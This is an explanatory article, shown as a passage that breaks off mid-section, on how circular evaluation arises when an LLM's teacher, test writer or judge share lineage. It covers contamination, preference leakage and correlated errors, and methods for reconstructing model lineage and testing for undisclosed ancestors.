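# Tracing Model Lineage Through Synthetic Data to Detect Circular Evaluation

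## How an evaluation becomes circular

An evaluation of an AI model is circular when its result depends partly on how closely the model is related to whatever made or graded the test. The problem mainly concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. People used to write the training examples and test questions for these systems and grade the answers. LLMs now do much of all three jobs because they are cheaper and faster. When one model, or two closely related models, does more than one of these jobs, a high score can mean that the tested model is good or that it resembles the model that wrote or graded the test, and the score alone is not enough to tell these apart.

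Concern about circular evaluation predates chatbots. Albrecht and Hwa showed in 2007 that an answer key made from one translation system's output favours systems of the same family, as Bae, Kil and colleagues (2026) recount in *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard*. Bae, Kil and colleagues also note that MMBench, an image-and-text benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method), uses the name "CircularEval" for a procedure that rotates the options of multiple-choice questions and is unrelated to kinship between models. Circularity does not require bad faith. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that the evaluation signal can leak into a system by accident, even when its developers and evaluators work independently.

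### How models train and grade other models

Developers build a language model in two stages. Pre-training on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, produces a base model. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Synthetic data is data that a program generates to resemble real-world data. For language models, that program, called the generator, is usually another language model. Synthetic data has replaced some of the human labour in post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

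The simplest post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on example prompts and the answers it should give. If another model wrote those answers, the method is called distillation; the model that wrote them is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats distillation as the special case of synthetic data in which the generator is a stronger model whose ability the developer wants to transfer. The student can learn to match the teacher's output probabilities or simply train on text the teacher produced. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions highly capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, so an important ancestor's outputs may make up a very small part of a training set.

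Preference training takes two or more ranked answers to the same prompt and pushes the model towards the higher-ranked ones. Either people or models can do the ranking. Zephyr, a small chat model, was trained on answers that stronger models had both written and ranked.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards the good ones. For mathematics and code, the grader can be an ordinary program that compares the answer with a known solution. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains that for open-ended tasks, which have no such check, developers break quality down into a rubric of explicit criteria, have a model assess each one, and combine the results into a single reward. The grading model contributes no text to the training data here, but its scoring tendencies determine which answers the model being trained learns to give.

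All of these models belong to the student's lineage, which consists of the models and datasets that shaped it, either through its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or through its training data. Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), in *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, used public documents to trace lineages back up to eight steps.

### The four roles

Models can fill up to four roles in an evaluation. The tested model is the one that the claim about a score or safety is about. The teacher wrote some of the tested model's training data. The test writer wrote the test items or their reference answers. The judge scores the tested model's answers or compares them with another model's.

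In an invented example, a company builds Heron, an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. It starts from its own base model and fine-tunes it on 50,000 answers from a teacher model, Osprey 1, which is larger and sold by another company. To show that Heron's advice is safe, the company tests it on a public benchmark of pharmacy questions and a new set of questions written by Osprey 2, the successor to Osprey 1. Osprey 2 is also the judge that grades Heron's answers.

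Osprey 1 and Osprey 2 belong to the same model family, a group of models from one developer that share a design, a name and much of their training data. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists family membership as one of three common relations between a generator and a judge. The other two are closer relations: identity, where one model does both jobs, and inheritance, where one model was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs.

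Heron shares no weights with either Osprey and is related to the judge only through training data. A check that compared only the developers' names would miss this link, because the two companies are unrelated. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI dental hygiene coach, distinguishes links through the base model from links through training data. Some of its judges come from the same family as a student's base model, and another comes from the family that supplied the training data.

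### Rewritten test items in the training data

The public benchmark has a question about a 70-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and wants ibuprofen for a sore knee. She should not take ibuprofen without medical advice, because the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The benchmark has been on the web for years, and Osprey 1's pre-training data included it. When Heron's developer asks Osprey 1 for training material, it produces a question about a man on a blood thinner who wants naproxen for his back. The developer then trains Heron on that question.

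This is contamination, meaning that the training data contains test items or their equivalents, even though nobody has copied anything. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) calls such a training item a semantic duplicate, because it is worded differently but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Developers usually clean their data by searching for strings it shares with the test, such as 13 words in a row or 50 identical characters, and the naproxen question shares neither with the original. No single cleaning method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found.

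Contamination of this sort inflates the score without making the grader miss mistakes, since Heron's answer about ibuprofen is right. But the score is no longer reliable evidence of how well Heron would answer patients whose questions it never trained on.

### A test built from the training material

Osprey 1 generated its 50,000 answers using a table of drug interactions, and the evaluators take the answer key for the public questions from the same table. If the table wrongly lists a dangerous pair of drugs as harmless, Heron learns the error, repeats it in the test, and is marked correct, which inflates its score and hides the failure.

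Bae and colleagues found a loop of this kind in the translation of a Korean royal diary. A character library gave the surname Sim as "Chim". The translation system was told to write "Chim", and an answer key from the same library counted it as correct. One model scored 0.944 when the supplied names were also the answer key. On names that human experts had marked and the system had not received, it scored 0.348, compared with 0.342 with no help.

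The shared material can also be a set of rules. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) trained models on standard Korean text that a program had converted into dialect, then scored them by counting dialect words from a list. The program's rules could produce every word on that list. Han then removed a fifth of the words from the rules and scored models only on those words. Synthetic data reproduced 8.1% of the gain from real dialect data, compared with 91.8% for a model trained with rules that included them. Scores on three measures that did not depend on the list did not fall.

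Deleting copied test items does not fix this, because the training data may contain none. The overlap is one step further back, in the table or the rules. It can also be partial. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, took constraints for some training prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and also reported the model's IFEval score.

A test writer's habits are another kind of shared material. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had three models write translation tests, with explicit instructions to vary the texts. Each model's texts still resembled one another, and the tests tended to favour the model that wrote them, more so when it also did the grading. Xu and colleagues measured this test-writer bias only for the writers themselves, so Heron's evaluators would have to find out whether Heron, a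 student of Osprey 2's predecessor, gains anything from the questions Osprey 2 wrote.

### A judge that rewards inherited style

Osprey 1 starts every answer with a one-line verdict, then gives a short list of cautions and ends by suggesting the user consult a pharmacist. After training on 50,000 examples, Heron does the same. Osprey 2 also writes this way, and it scores answers in this style higher than equally sound answers in plain paragraphs.

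Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They define it as a judge related to the teacher scoring the student higher than an equally able, unrelated judge would, because of inherited features such as style, format and wording. This mainly inflates scores, but it can also hide failures. When the judge gives only one overall verdict, a familiar format can make up for a missing warning. A sealed test that pharmacists wrote last week would not prevent this, because Heron answers every question in the inherited style.

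Evaluation becomes circular even more directly when the judge, or a related model, was used to build the system. Dietz and colleagues used Umbrela, a model-based grader of search results, to reorder the results of systems in a search competition, then scored the reordered results with Umbrela. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human assessors scored the same twelve between 0.68 and 0.72. The reordering also improved the results by human standards, but Umbrela's scores no longer measured the size of the improvement.

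### A judge that makes the same mistakes

The fresh questions have no answer key, so Osprey 2 judges whether Heron's advice is safe from what it learned in training. Both Ospreys wrongly treat a certain herbal remedy as safe to take with a heart drug, and Heron learned this error from its teacher. When Heron tells a patient that they can take the two together, Osprey 2 passes the answer.

Correlated errors are mistakes that two models make on the same items more often than independence would predict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate the effect for two models that check the same claims. If one wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of false claims if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second model's errors all fall within the first's. Ten times as many false claims then get past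 both models, even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

Shared errors always hide failures, but they can raise or lower the score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge that answers the questions itself marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same one, so it overrates models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also marks a right answer wrong when it gets the question wrong itself, so it underrates stronger models. Removing test items from the training data does not fix this, because the false belief about the remedy was never a test item. This may well be the worst of the four routes for a safety claim, because a few points of inflation can be tolerable, but a dangerous kind of answer that the judge cannot recognise stays hidden however many questions the evaluators add.

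### Kinship and inflation

So far, the inflation of Heron's score is only a suspicion. Kinship is a fact about lineage that gives a reason to test the score. To establish inflation, somebody has to compare the score with a more independent measure and find that the score is too high.

The comparison needs care because a new judge may be stricter with every model. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), GPT-4o-mini served as a grader during training and also graded the final test, a set of medical questions. The researchers then regraded the saved answers with GLM-5.3-Flash, which is from a different family. Two models that had trained with a GPT grader lost 3.1 and 5.1 points, while models that had trained with a single DeepSeek, Gemini or Qwen grader lost between 0.7 and 2.0. The extra loss among the models with a GPT grader, roughly one to four points, is a better estimate of inflation than their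 full drop. The overall ranking stayed similar, but the model that lost 5.1 points went from 2.6 points ahead of the model trained with a Qwen grader to half a point behind it.

Other checks found no clear inflation even when the judge and the tested model were related. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety evaluation of AI agents, used a panel of three judges, some of which shared a vendor with the tested models. Replacing the same-vendor judge changed the share of "safe" verdicts by at most 2.0 points, and every confidence interval included zero. With 250 samples per model and only one of the three judges replaced, this check could have missed a small bias, but a large one is unlikely. In *MemeCULT-1K* (2026), a test of how well models understand South Asian memes, a Qwen judge gave a Qwen model 3.27, below the 3.80 from human raters. Even in the experiments of Li and colleagues, where each judge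 had taught one of the student models, one pair of judges showed almost no leakage.

A score isn't necessarily sound just because the judge and the tested model have no known relation. Kim and colleagues found two models from different companies, with no publicly stated relation, that gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question both missed. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but barely changed how many false claims both accepted. Dietz and colleagues advise using several judges and leaving out the vote of any that shares lineage with the tested system. This precaution is sensible and easy to take, but it doesn't measure what the remaining judges miss.

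### The order of work

An investigator first reconstructs the lineage from papers, dataset descriptions and code, and draws it as a lineage graph, where points are models and datasets and arrows show which shaped which. For Heron, the graph would show the link to Osprey 2 and the drug table used for both the training answers and the answer key. Because public documents give only a lower bound on a model's ancestry, as Adhikesaven and colleagues stress, the investigator then tests for undisclosed ancestors.

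The investigator then uses the graph to decide where to look. If the training data can be inspected, the investigator first searches it for rewritten test items, since contaminated questions would confuse every later comparison. The next step is to test whether the benchmark favours its writer or the writer's relatives, and whether the judge favours their students. The investigator then measures shared errors, and should include judges with no known kinship to the tested model.

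The last step is to write the lineage statement, the part of an evaluation report that lists the generators and judges and their known relation to the tested model. Heron's statement would list Osprey 1 as teacher and Osprey 2 as test writer and judge, disclose the shared drug table, and give the size of any inflation the tests found.

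## Reconstructing a model's lineage from documents and code

Most of the evidence for a lineage graph is public but scattered. A developer may describe the training stages in a technical report, list the main datasets on a model card (the page that accompanies a released model), and give the exact data mixture only in a training script. Each dataset has its own card, paper and code, and these may be the only places that list the models used to make the data. Adhikesaven and colleagues spent many hours tracing a single model by hand and still did not have a reasonably complete graph. Their system, ModSleuth, released in June 2026, uses AI agents to automate this work. An investigator can run it, or follow similar steps by hand for the part of the graph relevant to an evaluation.

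### Gathering the documents

The investigator starts with the tested model's report, model card, code and release announcement, then collects the same documents for every model and dataset those documents mention. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried ModSleuth on four releases with unusually good documentation: Olmo 3, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, Hugging Face's small model SmolLM3, and DR Tulu, an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports. The research institute Ai2 released Olmo 3 with what it calls the "model flow", meaning every training stage, dataset and dependency, along with saved versions of the model.

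Code deserves as much attention as papers. Of the 9,112 dependencies in ModSleuth's full graph, 23.5% had evidence only in training code or scripts, 30.5% only in papers and technical reports, and 7.3% only in Hugging Face cards. An investigator who read only papers and reports would have missed at least 36% of the graph.

SmolTalk, a fine-tuning dataset for the earlier SmolLM2, is a typical case. Its card describes broad components such as summarisation and rewriting. In the code, one component passes news articles through Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Another takes instructions written by one of Meta's Llama models and filters them with a smaller Llama model. The Olmo 3 paper describes its preference pairs only in general terms, but data file names in a training script identify GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as sources.

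Code can also be misleading, because a model that appears only in a script may have done something minor, such as cleaning up formatting, and the files may have changed since the training run. For example, the public data for reproducing one Olmo 3 model changed after training, when the developers replaced some documents with a removal notice. The investigator should save a dated copy of each file and note which version of the model it belongs to.

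### Deciding which names mean the same thing

Documents and code can use several names for one model, or one name for several models. "Qwen3", for example, might mean Alibaba's whole family, one size of model, or one particular download. Treating two names for the same model as different models breaks a chain of ancestry, while merging two different models creates a false one.

ModSleuth uses an identity lattice, which relates the names, versions and repositories under which a model or dataset appears. When it assigns dependencies to a release, it ignores differences in capitalisation and punctuation but keeps the organisation's prefix, so two organisations' files with the same name stay separate. The dataset-mapping project *Tracing the Roots* converts informal names into Hugging Face identifiers and deletes any link whose supposed source is newer than the dataset built from it.

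To detect circular evaluation, the graph has to keep model versions separate and also record that they are related. Osprey 1 was Heron's teacher and Osprey 2 is its judge, so a search for a single model in both roles would find nothing. Merging the two versions would produce a false match, so it is better to keep them as separate points and label both with their family.

### Recording each dependency

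Adhikesaven and colleagues call a dependency direct if the upstream model or dataset shaped the tested model's weights or training data, and indirect if it only influenced development, for example as a benchmark used to choose between designs. They also record the operation behind each dependency, such as "generated by", "filtered by" or "trained from". A note that Olmo 3 "used Qwen" could mean that Qwen wrote training examples, removed some, or only served as a comparison, and these have very different consequences for a Qwen judge.

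The table groups the 1,654 verified dependencies that can be reached by going upstream from the four releases.

| Dependency | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Training data (direct) | Datasets that a model trained on | 813 |
| Operations on training data (direct) | Generating, rewriting, filtering or combining data, or checking it against a benchmark | 350 |
| Weights (direct) | Training further from an earlier model, merging models or compressing one | 28 |
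| Evaluation (indirect) | Benchmarks, and models or data for testing design choices | 360 |
| Methods (indirect) | Techniques borrowed from earlier work | 103 |

Operations on data outnumber inherited weights by more than twelve to one, so a family tree that showed only which models started from another's weights would leave out most of the ways one model shapes another. Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super and SmolLM3 all come from developers that pre-train their own base models, so the ratio is probably lower for the many small models that people fine-tune from an existing one.

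ModSleuth's list of operations has no separate entry for a model that grades answers during reinforcement learning, so an investigator looking for circular evaluation should add one. The indirect dependencies are also worth keeping because they include the benchmarks, and the investigator needs to check whether any of those also fed the training data.

A lineage record should include the evidence for every dependency, ideally the exact passage or line of code. ModSleuth stores about four pieces of evidence per dependency on average. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) also give each link a confidence level, based on how clearly the text supports it and how credible the document is, and have a person review the doubtful ones. This is worth copying because a long chain of dependencies can rest on a single poorly supported link.

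### Working upstream and querying the graph

The investigator then repeats the process for each upstream model and dataset until the documents run out. The graph grows quickly. ModSleuth found 409 ancestors for the Instruct version of Olmo 3, some of them eight steps away, and 465 for Nemotron 3 Super, up to five steps away. It found 78 for the base version of SmolLM3 and only 17 for DR Tulu.

Once the graph is in this form, the investigator can query it. For Heron, the investigator can list every model that wrote or graded part of the evaluation and check whether it, or another member of its family, is upstream of Heron, which turns up Osprey. A search for any benchmark or reference source with a path into both the training data and the test turns up the drug table. A hit from either search is a reason to look closer.

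For a particular evaluation, it makes sense to start from the tested model, the judge, the test writer and the benchmark, and trace each one upstream until the paths meet. This can leave large parts of the graph unexplored, but it reaches the relevant connections sooner.

### How much ModSleuth found

Adhikesaven and colleagues gave four general-purpose systems the same task, each with a single long prompt. The best, GPT-5.5 Pro, found 314 verified dependencies across the four releases, while ModSleuth found 1,060. This count includes only the upstream dependencies of each release that ModSleuth found while investigating that release. The larger figure of 1,654 also includes upstream dependencies that it found while investigating something else. The remaining 7,458 dependencies in the full graph belong to siblings, predecessors and other models that are not ancestors of any of the four.

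ModSleuth's advantage came almost entirely from the complicated releases. It found 613 dependencies for Nemotron 3 Super, against 156 for the best competitor, and 305 against 91 for Olmo 3. The gap was smaller for SmolLM3, at 98 against 77. For DR Tulu, GPT-5.5 Pro found 46 and ModSleuth found 44. A general-purpose model with a careful prompt may well be good enough for a small project with few upstream documents.

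The evaluation that produced these numbers is partly circular. ModSleuth runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each dependency counted as verified. Another Claude model, Opus 4.7, checked the larger graph. Adhikesaven and colleagues acknowledge that shared biases could affect both the extraction and the checking, and they recommend a verifier from a different model family. Their evaluation protocol describes no human audit of a sample of the verdicts.

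Outright favouritism towards Claude does not seem to explain the result, because Claude Code with a single prompt scored 275, below GPT-5.5 Pro. A more plausible problem is that Claude repeats its own misreadings. If it mistakes a comparison model for a teacher when extracting a dependency, it may do so again when checking that dependency. The verifier had to consult the cited evidence and look for independent support, which should catch many errors. Still, a person should read the evidence for any link that a safety claim depends on, which is usually a few passages.

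The counts exclude dependencies that the verifier refuted or found unclear, so the error rate of ModSleuth's raw output cannot be calculated from them. They also cannot show what share of the true dependencies ModSleuth missed, because nobody has a complete graph of any of these releases.

### The Claude model behind DR Tulu

DR Tulu is small enough to work through in full. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 16,000 example research sessions, each with reasoning, searches and a final answer. In the main text they name GPT-5 as the model that wrote these sessions. They then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, in which one OpenAI model wrote grading criteria and another applied them.

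ModSleuth found another teacher for DR Tulu, Claude Sonnet 3.7, by combining the DR Tulu paper with the code for Ai2 ScholarQA, since neither alone connects the two models. The paper's appendix mentions sessions from ScholarQA, a system that answers scientific questions from the literature, as an additional source of fine-tuning data. The ScholarQA code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default.

| Upstream model | What it did for DR Tulu | Evidence |
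|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supplied the starting weights | Main text of the paper |
| GPT-5 | Wrote example research sessions | Main text of the paper |
| GPT-4.1 | Wrote grading criteria during reinforcement learning | Main text of the paper |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Graded answers against those criteria | Main text of the paper |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Wrote ScholarQA sessions | Paper's appendix, then the default setting in ScholarQA's code |

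The last row rests on weaker evidence than the others. A default setting shows what a program usually does, but somebody could have changed it for this dataset. An investigator should record the link as probable and ask the developers which setting they used.

Someone who wanted an independent judge for DR Tulu might read the main text, see three OpenAI models and choose Claude. That judge would probably belong to the same family as one of DR Tulu's teachers. ScholarQA, which supplied some of DR Tulu's training material, is also one of the systems that Shao and colleagues compare with DR Tulu. On a benchmark of scientific literature questions, DR Tulu scored 88.3 and a version of ScholarQA that runs on Claude Sonnet scored 87.7.

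Some training and benchmark questions may also come from the same source. Some of DR Tulu's training prompts are real user queries from OpenScholar, and Shao and colleagues cite the OpenScholar paper as one of two sources for the literature benchmark. They describe their reinforcement-learning prompts as "partially out-of-distribution relative to our evaluation datasets", so some similarity is possible. This evidence doesn't show that 88.3 is too high, but it does show which questions to compare. The graph is useful mainly because it narrows the search in this way.

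### Qwen models in Olmo 3 and Nemotron

Ai2 mentions in its Olmo 3 paper that it used Qwen3-32B as a judge. The training scripts show that, for a set of Olmo 3 models called RL-Zero, Qwen3-32B graded answers to prompts that had no checkable solution. Its grades could therefore influence which examples the developers kept and which answers they rewarded. If an evaluator later used Qwen3-32B to grade one of these models, the judge would be scoring answers from a model trained partly to get high grades from that same judge.

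The RL-Zero models also have a more distant Qwen ancestor. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct rewrote code for Olmo 3's midtraining, a stage between pre-training and post-training, and the RL-Zero models descend from the resulting model. Their model cards do not mention this. Elsewhere in midtraining, Ai2 rebuilt three existing datasets with Qwen models. In at least two cases it did so to replace Llama, because Qwen has a more permissive licence. Using Qwen for this work made a Qwen judge less independent of Olmo 3.

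NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super has a similar connection. During reinforcement learning, NVIDIA scored the model's answers with a reward model it had built from Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507. An investigator has to combine the Nemotron paper, the reward model's card and the preference data's card to establish this connection.

So a Qwen judge would be related to the models of two American developers that have no corporate tie to Alibaba. In ModSleuth's graph, Qwen models were used directly in making 167 other models and datasets, Llama models in 157, DeepSeek models in 81 and GPT-4 in 65. The most common generator, filter or judge is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with 70 uses. For each of the four releases, between 75% and 82% of the upstream dependencies come from outside the developer's organisation. Evaluators may not find a judge with no connection to an open model, and may have to choose the most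 distantly connected one and test it for bias.

### Benchmarks that also supplied training data

Adhikesaven and colleagues call it "training–evaluation coupling" when a benchmark appears on both sides of the graph. They stress that this is often subtler than test questions leaking into the training data, and the cases they describe vary widely in how much they should worry an evaluator.

GSM8K is a set of school-level math problems that its creators split into a training set and a test set. The data mixture for Olmo 2 lists the training set and synthetic problems in a similar style, and Ai2 reports GSM8K scores for both Olmo 2 and Olmo 3. The training set is meant to be trained on, but a model trained on it is then tested on a familiar kind of problem, so its score is weaker evidence of general mathematical ability than a reader might assume.

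Olmo 3's developers reused constraints from IFEval, such as a word limit, in training prompts. A model could get better at these particular constraints without having seen any IFEval test prompt. The developers also took some constraints from IFBench-Train, a separate training set. An evaluator could test the model on constraints from neither source to see how far its ability to follow constraints extends.

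SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in software projects, is the most serious of these cases. NVIDIA features the score prominently for Nemotron 3 Super, but one of that model's reinforcement learning datasets contains data derived from the benchmark. NVIDIA also reports a score for Nemotron-Cascade, but for that model it removed every fine-tuning example that came from a software project in the benchmark. Any comparison of the two scores should mention this difference in training data.

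Several benchmarks in the full graph are used for both evaluation and training. GSM8K has 25 evaluation links and 43 training links. MATH, a set of harder competition problems, has 31 and 30, and IFEval has 27 and 18. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 45 evaluation links and only 9 training links. These counts are useful for choosing a benchmark, though a low training count could also mean that developers do not report how they use it.

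### Mapping datasets

Most training datasets reuse older ones, so they have long lineages of their own. *Tracing the Roots* (April 2026) maps these connections for post-training data. Li, Shang and colleagues started from 83 popular datasets and had AI agents read each one's Hugging Face page, find the related papers, code and blog posts, and identify its sources. The agents had to ignore datasets that the documents mention only as benchmarks or comparisons. Repeating the process on those sources, and on their sources in turn, produced a graph of 430 datasets and 971 links.

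The graph distinguishes five kinds of link between a new dataset and an older one. The new dataset can include the older one directly, contain reworded versions of its questions, pair its questions with new answers from a stronger model, contain new questions and answers generated using it as a seed, or combine items from several sources. When the documents are vague, the agents infer the kind of link from context or record it as direct inclusion, so some links may overstate how much of the older dataset the new one contains.

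Caco-1.3M, a large mathematics training set, contains problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark but does not list it as a source. Two of the datasets it draws on, DeepScaleR-Preview-Dataset and Big-Math-RL-Verified, include Omni-MATH. Li, Shang and colleagues searched Caco-1.3M for exact copies of the benchmark's 4,406 olympiad-level problems and found 1,672, or 37.95%. A developer who trained on Caco-1.3M and then reported an Omni-MATH score could therefore have contaminated the test without choosing to train on Omni-MATH.

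The graph showed how the problems reached each dataset, but exact matching was needed to count them, because ancestry alone cannot predict the amount. Light-R1-SFTData has Omni-MATH as a direct source yet contains only 2.77% of the problems, while Caco-1.3M is a step further away and contains far more. Exact matching misses reworded problems, so the true figures may be higher.

The same laboratory published an earlier version of the graph in *OpenDataArena* (OpenDataArena Team, December 2025). That version started from 70 datasets and reached 411, with 941 links. The later graph is close in size, but its average depth is much lower, at 2.92 for mathematics and 1.05 for general-purpose data, compared with 5.18 and 4.83 in the earlier one. The most likely reason is that the averages cover different sets of datasets, since the later graph has many general-purpose datasets with no recorded source.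 Depth figures from different lineage graphs are therefore hard to compare, and the lower averages are not evidence that the ancestries became shorter.

Comparing the two papers also shows that one dataset's ranking may be inflated. OpenDataArena's main purpose is to rank datasets by training the same base model on each one and testing the result. When the base model was Qwen2.5-7B, AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first for mathematics and third for code, which the OpenDataArena Team attributes to the breadth and diversity of its sources. The later matching found 28.94% of Omni-MATH in this dataset, along with 45 of 101 problems from a version of LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Both benchmarks contribute to the OpenDataArena scores. Omni-MATH is one of nine mathematics tests, so contamination may explain little of the mathematics result, but somebody should recompute the ranking without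 the affected tests.

For detecting circular evaluation, the main weakness of both graphs is that their nodes are datasets, not models. They can show that a training set inherited a benchmark's questions, but not which model wrote the answers. For example, *Tracing the Roots* treats GPT4-LLM-Cleaned, a collection of answers written by GPT-4, as an original source. A lineage graph for a judge would need to include GPT-4 upstream of that dataset. An investigator can use these graphs to trace contaminated questions, but needs something like ModSleuth's combined graph to find models trained on a judge's outputs.

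### Tracing items by their content

*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) relies much less on what dataset creators declare. It studies datasets for reinforcement learning with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. Developers often publish these datasets without explaining where the data came from. The paper's method, ATLAS, goes through the datasets in order of release and gives each question a short code computed from its text, so identical questions get identical codes. If a question has no exact match, ATLAS looks for older ones with a similar meaning, and a person decides whether they are the same. When more than 1% of the questions remain unexplained, the researchers look for a missing source, add it and start again.

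In this way Huang and colleagues traced more than 99.7% of about 1.45 million items to 20 original sources, such as a particular competition or website. Many datasets that look independent are therefore different selections from the same pool. One dataset, Eurus-2-RL-Data, turned multiple-choice questions from an older collection into open-ended ones, and many later datasets inherited the converted versions. They also compared the datasets with 14 mathematics benchmarks and found 36,148 leaked items, counting only very close matches.

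Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on two datasets, with and without the leaked items. The average score was slightly higher without them in all four comparisons. The largest rise was from 24.4 to 26.1, and just over half of it came from one competition test with 30 problems, so chance may have played a part. The researchers suggest that the leaked problems may have been too noisy or too hard to learn from. A path from a benchmark to a model's training data therefore does not establish that the model's score is inflated, even when the data contains copied questions.

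Content matching can recover sources that nobody declared, but only if the investigator has both datasets. It also takes a lot of manual work. Huang and colleagues inspected 30 to 50 examples from each dataset to put the questions into a common format. They could trace some branches back only to about 2014 because older papers and datasets are disappearing. Since the method matches questions, it does not identify a teacher model that wrote the answers or a judge model that graded them. It works best as a supplement to documents, especially for checking whether a dataset with a vague description is new.

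### When the documents run out

A graph built from documents contains only what somebody wrote down. Ai2 published almost everything about Olmo 3, and the Instruct version has 409 known ancestors. A model whose developer published nothing about its training data would have almost no known ancestors, even if it shared as much lineage with the judge as Olmo 3 does, or more. A reader who compared the two graphs would wrongly conclude that the second model was more independent of the judge. Adhikesaven and colleagues expect their graphs to miss the most for closed or partly disclosed models.

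The lineage of an open project also cannot be fully traced if it depends on closed models. DR Tulu's 17 known ancestors include GPT-5 and Claude, whose developers do not publish their training data, so its lineage may be less simple than it looks. If GPT-5 learned from another model's outputs, DR Tulu inherited that influence too, but public documents will not show it.

The graph should therefore distinguish between a source that is known to be original and one whose history is missing. *Tracing the Roots* does not always do this, since it treats both datasets with no identifiable source and datasets released before 2020 as endpoints. For a safety evaluation, the investigator should write "not disclosed" wherever the history is missing and list the relations that the gap could hide. If any of these possible relations involves the judge or the test writer, the next step is to test the models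 themselves for signs of undisclosed ancestors.

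## Testing a model for undisclosed ancestors

When the documents do not give a model's full history, an investigator can look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. A model may derive from another model's weights, as when a company fine-tunes an open model and releases it under a new name, or it may have learned from another model's outputs. These two kinds of ancestry need different tests.

Confusing the two can falsely reassure an evaluator. Heron shares no weights with either Osprey, so if its developer had never mentioned Osprey 1, a test for inherited weights would correctly find no link. An evaluator who took this as proof of independence would keep Osprey 2 as the judge. Most of the hidden links that matter for circular evaluation probably come from training data, since operations on data far outnumber inherited weights in ModSleuth's graph. Tests for a hidden teacher are newer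 and much less reliable than tests for inherited weights.

### Inherited weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derived model keeps many of its parent's behaviors, including which token (a word or piece of a word) it produces after an unpredictable opening. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) bases a statistical test on this similarity. The tester gives the same random openings to the tested model and the suspected parent, and counts how often both produce the same next token. Any two competent models agree some of the time, so the tester also compares the tested model with controls, which are unrelated models of a similar kind. The test classifies the model as derived only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

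Suppose that on 1,000 openings a model agrees with its suspected parent 46% of the time, and with the closest of ten controls 38% of the time. The eight-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors, which is more than chance would explain even after correcting for ten comparisons. The 46% alone would be weak evidence of descent, since agreement with a control reaches 38%.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, all with 4 billion parameters or fewer. With 3,000 openings per model, 90–95% of the parents it identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true parents. The choice of controls made a large difference. With only four random controls, the share of correct verdicts fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on another with many specialised models. Using more openings found more true parents but also produced more false positives, because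 the test began to detect similarities between models even when neither was derived from the other.

This approach has trouble with deployed chatbots because they usually receive each prompt inside a chat template, which can add a system message and other formatting that change the next word. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) avoids this by comparing answers to multiple-choice questions. It selects 40 of 3,000 questions that the suspected parent gets wrong in the same way whatever the order of the options, and that an unrelated model seldom gets wrong in that way. Right answers are poor evidence of ancestry because any capable model gives them, while an unusual mistake is more likely to come from a parent.

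In one demonstration, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct matched its parent's choice on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while Qwen3-1.7B matched that same parent on 10. On 40 random questions, they matched it 32 and 21 times. Zhang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated because it does not derive from the same weights. Someone looking for circular evaluation would still put both models in one family, so a model that this literature calls "unrelated" may still belong to the same family.

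Across 770 pairs of models, a related pair got a higher Stemma score than an unrelated pair 96.7% of the time. The equivalent figure for Model Provenance Testing was 55.6%, close to chance. But when Zhang and colleagues sent every prompt without a chat template, Model Provenance Testing reached 98.8% and Stemma 96.5%. Stemma's main advantage is that it works through an ordinary chat interface, which is often all an outsider has. However, the investigator needs the suspected parent's answer probabilities to choose the questions.

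Neither test is meant to find a teacher. The Stemma benchmark includes a Mistral model trained on outputs from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Zhang and colleagues group it with Mistral, whose weights it inherited, and do not include DeepSeek among the possible parents.

### Scoring candidate teachers

To find a teacher, an investigator might measure the tested model's loss on each candidate's text, but a low loss is not enough to identify the teacher. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens in the text, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. A student should have a low loss on its teacher's text, but nearly any student will also have a low loss on text from a candidate that writes in a plain, predictable way.

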